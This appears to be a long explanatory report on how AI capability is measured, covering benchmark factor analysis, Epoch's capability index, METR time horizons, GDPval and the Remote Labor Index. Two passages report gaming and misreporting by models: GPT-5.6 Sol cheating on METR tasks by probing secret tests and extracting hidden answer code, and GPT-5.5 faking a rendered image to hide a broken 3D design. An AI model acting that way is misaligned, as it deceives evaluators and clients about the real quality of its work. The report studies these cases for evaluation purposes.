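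The games could be used to test whether learning lasts. The foundation records how many actions people need on a first attempt and how few would be enough for someone who already knew the rules. The difference is roughly the number of actions spent exploring. If the first number is 200 and the second is 80, a person who returned a week later might need about 100. A model with fixed weights and no saved notes would need about 200 again, but with saved notes it might do as well as the person. The official scores do not include a second attempt. They are also of little use for measuring carry-over between games, because the designers made the games as different as they could.

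To make learning last without notes, developers have to change the model's weights. The 2024 contest entry that scored 53.5% changed them temporarily, using test-time training. In this technique, a program makes extra examples from a puzzle's own grids, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and trains the model on these before it answers. The winners of the 2025 contest used it with a small model and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Such systems usually discard the changes afterwards, so what they learn from one puzzle doesn't carry over to the next.

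Keeping the changes leads to a difficulty called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task makes a model worse at an old one. For example, a model with two weights, both equal to 1, might answer an old question by adding them, which correctly gives 2. It answers a new question with the first weight alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new question raises the first weight to 3, so the model now answers 4 to the old one. Setting the second weight to −1 would have made both answers right, but training on the new question alone doesn't change that weight. A language model has billions of weights that serve many purposes at once, so the same thing can happen on a large scale.

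In June 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a system in which a model writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. They rewarded the model for notes that led to better answers later, when it could no longer see the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage itself and 47% after training on its own notes. But as it studied one passage after another, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

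In October, Jessy Lin and colleagues tried to limit the forgetting by updating only a small set of memory weights that the model used much more for the new facts than for other text. They taught a model new facts and then tested it on general questions it had been able to answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% after a common method that trains a small number of added weights, and by 11% after their own method, which taught the new facts equally well.

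An 11% loss from one batch of facts is a large improvement, but similar losses every week for a year could become serious. Both experiments also used small models and mostly tested facts, which a model could look up in a file instead. Over a year, an employee gains mostly skill and judgement, and neither experiment tested whether a model can build these up over months without losing what it had already learned.

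## One ability or many

The leading models do well at programming, science questions and unfamiliar games. They may have one broad ability that helps with all of these, or their developers may have trained them in many separate skills. The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has prepared a model for, where a broad ability should help but separate skills may not. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their main tool, factor analysis.

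### How factor analysis works

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, underlies all the scores. Researchers now look for something similar in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests.

They start with a table of scores. In this invented one, four models have taken three tests.

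| Model | Maths | Law | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The next step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. The average maths score is 55, and the models' scores differ from it by −15, −5, −5 and +25. In law the differences are −5, −15, −5 and +25. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the results gives 75 + 75 + 25 + 625 = 800. The squared differences add up to 900 for each test, so the correlation is 800 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.89. The other two pairs of tests give the same figure.

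Researchers then rescale the tests so that each has a variance of 1, and look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. When all three correlations have the same value r, the weights are equal and the component accounts for

(1 + 2r) ÷ 3 = (1 + 2 × 0.89) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.93

of the total variance. One number per model therefore captures 93% of the differences in the table. Factor analysis in the strict sense does much the same, but it first sets aside the part of each test's variance that no other test shares, so its percentages tend to be lower.

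A general factor summarizes the scores, but it need not correspond to anything inside a model. Godfrey Thomson made this objection to Spearman in 1916. Suppose each test draws equally on six unrelated skills, and any two tests share three skills. Their scores will correlate at 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5, and a general factor will appear even though there is no general ability.

### One factor or three?

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies, leaving 591. Nine of the 12 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to medicine. The other three covered arithmetic word problems, common sense and reading.

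All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50%. Part of the difference may come from the tests. Models don't get tired, so their tests can have thousands of questions and give very consistent results. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a human intelligence test, which would include visual puzzles and memory.

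Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they are unsure whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Gignac defines intelligence in terms of performance on novel tasks. A student who has studied both law and medicine will do well in both exams, but her results mainly show what she has learned. A language model has in effect studied every subject it is tested on. The statistics can't distinguish intelligence from achievement, because a model that reasons well and a model that has studied widely would both score well in every subject.

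*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. The factors were comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling, which is skill at predicting text. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. This is evidence that at least two abilities are involved, because a single ability can't be both higher and lower in the same model.

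The studies conflict less than they seem to. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension in Burnell's analysis correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. When psychologists find correlated abilities like these in people, they often explain the correlations with a higher-level general factor. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test collections that omit too many kinds of ability.

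A single factor can describe test scores well and still leave some correlations unexplained. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor in the scores of a public leaderboard, but MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems correlated more than the factor could explain, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics. A test of common sense and a test of resistance to popular misconceptions correlated less than expected. Some of what people regard as common sense is false, so a model that has learned it may do better on the first test and worse on the second.

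### After reasoning models

Most of the models in these studies came out before reasoning models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and again found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks. If ten tests measure nearly the same thing, running all ten reveals little more than running two or three.

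Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that reasoning models weakened the general factor. He analysed results on four tests (two of mathematics, one of programming, and MMLU) separately for models from different periods.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
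| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first improved everything at once by building larger models, then made some models especially good at long chains of reasoning. In the last period, a second component appears, which he interprets as depth of search rather than breadth of recall.

This is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it, as Krakauer himself says. Scores from four models can produce at most three components, so even random scores would give the largest one at least a third of the variance. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these tests by then. When two models score 95% and 96%, their order can easily be due to chance, which lowers the test's correlation with other tests whether or not the models are specialized.

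### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension describes most of the differences between models, it should be possible to give each model a single score, even when the models have taken different tests. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

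score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. A steep slope means the score rises quickly from near zero to near 100% as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

The scale needs a fixed point, so Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of reading and common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60, and its predicted score on WinoGrande is therefore

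1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.6)) ≈ 0.83.

GPT-5, at 2.65, should get about 93%. On a harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 14% and GPT-5 57%, so the harder benchmark separates the two models much more clearly than the easy one. Models tested on both easy and hard benchmarks link the two, which lets the index compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The curve starts at 0%, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns some points, but this matters little for strong models.

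Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Its predictions were good where there was enough data, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The published index uses a more convenient scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table gives Epoch's values for some record-setting models.

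| Released | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without a reasoning stage. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the pace rose by 90% in April 2024, though the exact date and size of the change are uncertain. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting such accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

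A rising index doesn't mean that every skill has improved equally. Epoch also publishes indices for mathematics and software engineering, but *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch scales them to the same level as the general index, so they can show that a model is better at mathematics than its general score suggests, but not whether models as a whole have improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering.

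### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for patterns that a single score misses. The first principal component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark counted positively towards it. The second was only just larger than expected from random data. Models scored high on it if they did unusually well on office and computer tasks but poorly on video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

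The article considers two explanations for the first component, both of which would produce much the same benchmark scores. One is that a single ability underlies all the skills, so improving it makes the model better at everything. The other is that the skills are unrelated, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

Claudiness gives some support to the second explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and its models did not become equally good at difficult mathematics. But the component is small and borderline, and any pattern is less certain because Epoch had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models. The heavy spending on specialized training data is better evidence, but it is not conclusive because training in one field may also help in others.

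Other evidence favours a broad ability. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The drop might be much larger if the skills were quite separate. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks whose results developers report with benchmarks they ignore. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months' progress, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers have no obvious reason to train for benchmarks they ignore, so targeted practice on particular tests is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. They may still have trained the same skills with other material.

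A fairer test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the training data. The games in ARC-AGI-3 were close to this in spring 2026, and models that were strong by most measures failed at them. This suggests their ability was less broad than their other scores implied, though the harness caused some of the failures. Later models did far better, but they may have been trained on similar games.

### Humanity's Last Exam

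Another way to measure breadth is to put many subjects into one exam. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than 100 subjects, including classics, chemistry and ecology. Each question has a short answer that a computer can mark, and the organisers kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed.

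Because of this selection, the first scores were bound to be low. OpenAI's o1 got less than 10%, which shows that the filter worked but is weak evidence of how much o1 knew in general. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. The leading models are now several generations newer, so the best current score is probably well above that.

Very difficult questions are also hard to mark correctly. FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers. The organisers commissioned a review and estimated that about 18% of the questions were faulty. Either figure would make a near-perfect score in those subjects suspicious, because a model would have to give the official answer even when that answer was wrong.

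The exam's total is also a poor measure of breadth, since about 41% of the questions are mathematical. A model that gets 70% in mathematics and 20% in everything else scores

0.41 × 70 + 0.59 × 20 ≈ 40.5%,

about the same as a model that gets 40% in every subject. To tell the specialist from the generalist, one has to look at the scores for each subject.

### Skills that rise together

The invented table at the start of this section shows how a general factor can arise from progress alone. Suppose that models A, B and C came out in the same year and D a year later. Without D, the correlation between any two tests falls from 0.89 to −0.5, because a model that is average in one subject is more likely to have its weak spot in another. The three older models therefore show no general factor. One appears only when D is included, because D is better at everything, and its developer might have achieved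 that by working on each subject separately.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch points out that benchmarks covering models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 will rank those models similarly almost regardless of what they test. Rankings can differ more when benchmarks cover only recent models. Krakauer adds that most models learn from overlapping web text, which could make their scores on different benchmarks rise together even if the skills involved were largely unrelated.

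These explanations don't account for everything. Half of the models in Ilić and Gignac's full sample had been on Hugging Face for less than five months, so the spread of dates was fairly small. The models differed greatly in size, but size correlated at only 0.54 with the general factor, so it accounted for about 29% (0.54²) of the differences. However, many models on the site are modified versions of a few originals, such as Meta's Llama. If one original is better than another in every subject, all its modified versions may be too, which would make a few real differences look like hundreds.

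Researchers would learn more about whether AI systems have one ability or many by training a model further in one field and measuring how much it improves in others. More correlations from existing models will not settle the question.

### What one number leaves out

Composite indices can disagree about how much better one model is than another. Krakauer scores models from 0 to 100 and gives GPT-4 58, GPT-4o 86 and o1-preview 100, so GPT-4o is two-thirds of the way from GPT-4 to o1-preview. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o is less than a third of the way from GPT-4 to o1-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview. The scales use different tests and treat high scores differently. Krakauer's method uses percentages, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as one from 50% to 55%. On the logistic curve that Ho and colleagues use, the rise from 90% to 95% takes nearly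 four times as much extra capability.

The choice of tests can also change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model gets 80% in mathematics and 60% on computer tasks, while another gets the reverse. An index that averages two mathematics tests and one computer test puts the first model ahead, 73% to 67%. With one mathematics test and two computer tests, the second model leads by the same margin. Ho and colleagues rate o4-mini above Claude Opus 4, but these two are near opposite ends of the Claudiness scale, so a different mix of benchmarks might well reverse them. Splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight in their index.

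Epoch AI tries to choose benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable and widely used, and that the best models have not mastered, but Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers and customers also tend to build tests for the things they hope models can do, and a skill that is hard to score is less likely to have a benchmark.

A single scale works worse still when it includes people. Most people find the simpler ARC puzzles easy but do badly on GPQA's science questions. Early language models did about as well as non-specialists on GPQA but failed nearly all the puzzles, so no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and models. Researchers who compare AI with people therefore often use a profile of several abilities.

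Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model lacks. If all models score zero on a test of learning a job over several months, their scores don't vary, so the test cannot correlate with the others and drops out of the analysis. The other tests could still produce a strong general factor.

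## Length and reliability of unaided work

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sorts tasks by how long they take people, whereas most benchmarks give a one-minute question the same weight as a day of programming. METR defines a system's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

### How METR calculates the horizon

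METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If two people finish in 2 and 8 hours, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.

METR then runs the model six times on each task, in a harness and without human help. It fits a logistic curve like the one behind Epoch's index, with the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty:

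P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task length and h is the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), are 0 at a success rate of 50% and about 1.39 at 80%. They fall by b each time the task doubles in length.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

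### Claude Opus 4.5 as an example

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon in December 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. David Rein of METR explains what the 50% figure means in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

The longer time is 289 minutes, which is 10.7 times 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. The slope is therefore

b = 1.39 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.4.

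With that slope, one can read other success rates off the curve. Only the 80% and 50% rows are METR's estimates. The other rows are illustrative and assume the curve holds at every length.

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 33% | 16 hours |

The curve probably does not hold at all task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight line. Tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Opus may therefore do little better on seven-minute tasks than on 27-minute ones, which makes the 90% row doubtful.

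The two horizons can also grow at different rates. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post (tdo, 2025), reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 doubled the 50% horizon but added only two minutes to the 80% horizon. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would have noticed much less progress than the headline 50% figure suggested.

### Which half of the tasks?

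Suppose that a long task were just a chain of equal steps, with the same small risk of failure at each one. A model with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would then succeed on a task of t minutes with probability

0.5^(t ÷ 289).

This gives a success rate of 80% at 93 minutes and 10% at 16 hours. Opus's fitted curve is flatter, with 80% at 27 minutes and 33% at 16 hours. Length is therefore only part of what makes a task hard for a model, since some short tasks include something it can't do and some long ones suit it well.

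METR found this directly with GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters to anyone who plans to try again after a failure. If every task had a 50% chance, three attempts would succeed at least once 87.5% of the time. If only a third of the tasks have that chance, a third are certain and a third are hopeless, the figure is

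⅓ + ⅓ × 0.875 = 62.5%.

Even then, somebody has to recognise which attempt succeeded.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a graph based on 50% success shows nothing about reliability, and asks for results at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. If one task in 50 has a faulty scorer that rejects every answer, even a perfect system gets only 98%. This is a good reason not to publish a 99% horizon, but buyers still lack the figure they need for work where mistakes are expensive.

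### From minutes to hours

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded 50% horizons for the leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The last column gives the horizon's doubling time between each model and the one before it, calculated from the rounded figures.

| Released | Model | 50% horizon | Months per doubling |
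|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | – |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 6.3 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours | 3.7 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3.0 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Unclear |

GPT-5's figure here is higher than the 2 hours 17 minutes above because METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026.

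METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019 and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024. With the new tasks, METR (2026) found doubling times of 196 days for the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These figures differ mainly because they start at different dates and progress has sped up. Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. Starting from 12 hours, the length after a year would be about 44 hours if it doubled every 196 days and about 206 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

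The 89-day figure rests on the fewest models, but Fithian's result suggests that the acceleration is real. Tasks hardly get harder over most of the range from 4 to 40 minutes, so that increase should have been the easiest to achieve, yet it took developers the longest.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty like the λ term in the recommender formula. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, and Opus 4.6's fell from about 14½ hours to 12. The newest models were affected most because they solve most of the tasks. Their 50% point is therefore near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, where a slightly flatter curve moves it hours higher.

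### A few long tasks decide the result

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the tasks used to measure the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. A test can find a model's limit only if it includes tasks the model fails. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, so the entry for Mythos is closer to a lower bound than an estimate.

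OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a further problem by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of doing the work. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Before Sol's release, METR (2026) evaluated it and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same harness.

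Sol's horizon is about 11 hours if METR scores the cheating runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it scores them as successes. A hypothetical example shows how the gap can get so large. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 45% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through these two points crosses 50% at 11 hours, or about a day and a half of work. If cheating raises the second figure to 67%, the curve crosses 50% at about 290 hours, or about seven weeks of work, which is far longer than any task in the test.

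Neither figure is a satisfactory measure of what Sol can do. Sol might have succeeded honestly on some of the runs where it cheated, so 11 hours could be too low. The higher figure counts programs written to fool the tests as successes, though an employer who asked for a working program would not accept them. The harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate.

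### Timing the people

A model's time horizon depends as much on how long the tasks take people as on the model itself. METR's contractors come to each task with little background, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knew the project might need far less time, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

METR also averages only successful attempts. If a third person had worked on the four-hour task above for 16 hours and given up, it would still count as a four-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

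The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that affects all tasks equally does not change the growth rate. If METR had halved every human time, GPT-4's horizon would be 2 minutes instead of 4 and Opus 4.6's would be 6 hours instead of 12, but Opus 4.6's would still be 180 times as long as GPT-4's. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

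Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, reject human time as a measure of difficulty. Different tasks are indeed hard for people and computers, since a person needs a day to add up numbers that a spreadsheet adds instantly. But human time predicts AI success well on METR's tasks. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the models of early 2025 solved nearly all the tasks that took people under four minutes and less than 10% of those that took more than about four hours. This supports using human time as a rough measure of difficulty for programming, though not for every kind of work.

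### Other fields and messier work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, using existing benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, self-driving, and computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew exponentially in these fields too, but their lengths were very different. Horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, so a model with a two-hour horizon in software had one of about one to three minutes in computer use. Computer use has improved since those 2025 models, but METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

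Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Marcus and Davis describe one in which a program has to match payments across time zones and currencies. Experts took almost 24 hours, but they had a 3,000-word specification that defined a correct result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR acknowledges: the tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. He concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a system that could not manage the tidy version of a job would be unlikely to manage the messy one. But METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

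OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a comparison with real work. It estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

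If we treat the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, we can draw METR's curve through these figures. The 50% horizon then rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 21 minutes in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. This is a crude calculation from two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon also grew much faster than the 80% horizon between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. However, METR's longer record shows similar trends at both levels, so the difference may not last.

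Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* arrives at similar 80% horizons for real research tasks, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than expected from extending METR's trend with Epoch's index. The expected figures are projections, since METR did not measure those models. Part of the gap also comes from the human times used to measure task length. Naam notes that a specialist may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. If the companies' estimates assume specialists, that alone could reduce the gap to a factor of three or four, which would still be a large difference between tidy tasks and real ones.

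METR has been adding messier tasks to its tests. In an experiment from July 2026, it gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The better models thus did what might take a person two or three working days, although the estimate of human time is very uncertain.

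In METR's latest update, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and getting harder to measure. The new tests include tasks far longer than the old ones and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on automatically scored tasks remained exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Models are improving in these areas too. METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

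### Why a long horizon is more than search, but not breadth

METR does not count a job as a long task if people could simply divide it up. Looking for a few facts in ten million words might take one person months, but a thousand people could each read a part. METR likewise treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Under this rule, most of what a search engine is good at does not count as a long task.

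A typical long task in METR's sense is repairing a complicated program in which each fix exposes another fault. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so nobody can look up the whole sequence in advance. A search engine could return a finished solution if someone had published one, but METR has kept most of its tasks private. METR also observed in 2025 that agents failed more often because they struggled to string actions together than because they lacked the knowledge for a single step. Better retrieval would not have helped much with the first kind of failure.

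A narrow system can have a long horizon. Working out a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months, and AlphaFold predicts many structures in minutes. Measured on that task alone, its horizon would be longer than any language model's in the table. METR's main figure comes from a wider range of tasks, but nearly all are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model could double its horizon on these tasks every three months without improving at the work of a nurse, a teacher or an office manager.

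## Paid work and real projects

A customer who pays for a floor plan or a sales quote wants it to be good enough to use, but usually can't test that automatically. METR's tasks come mostly from programming, where automatic tests are common. To assess AI in other kinds of work, researchers have taken tasks from real jobs and had people judge the results. Companies have also given AI some of their own large projects and published what happened.

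### Matching professionals on office tasks

*GDPval*, an OpenAI paper by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), presents 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list and follow certain World Health Organization standards. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

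For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. In the first results, they rated work by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

Ties count in the model's favour, so that score is further from parity than it looks. If 14% of comparisons end in a tie, a model as good as the experts would win 43% and tie 14%, for a score of 57%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 57% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties, so the graders preferred its work more than twice as often as they preferred the expert's.

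Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. The comparisons were also not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A bigger limitation is that each prompt contains everything the model needs to know about the job. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, and models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context.

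Some early failures came from not checking the output. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of its PDF files. When the researchers told it to convert its files to images and inspect them, the squares disappeared, and its win rate across all tasks rose by five points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model a "step change in professional work", but its tables of results include no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test and rated Astra about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have stopped too early. Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol on another Artificial Analysis test, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks.

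### Freelance projects that a client would accept

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their test projects from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The 240 projects range from product animations to architecture and data analysis, and each includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects took the freelancers an average of 29 hours, and half cost $200 or less.

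Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Manus, the best of the first agents, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, corrupted files in 18%, and missing parts in 36%, including some videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

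Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because they rejected nearly everything. If two evaluators each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random, they would agree

0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95%

of the time. The agreement therefore does little to show that they could reliably tell which few projects were acceptable, though an eight-second video is not a borderline case.

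Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts it at 16.1% in *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

Better models explain only part of the increase. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each draft the way a demanding client would. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more per token. The center gives no score for an older model in the new setup, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed.

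The center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom as a 3D model and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was misshapen, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good picture. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to notice this, and AI judges, like the agents they grade, are weak at operating 3D software.

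### Why the two tests disagree

In early 2026 the same model could look nearly ready to replace professionals or nearly useless, depending on the test.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Professionals wrote them for the test | Mostly past freelance jobs |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
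| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 2.5% |

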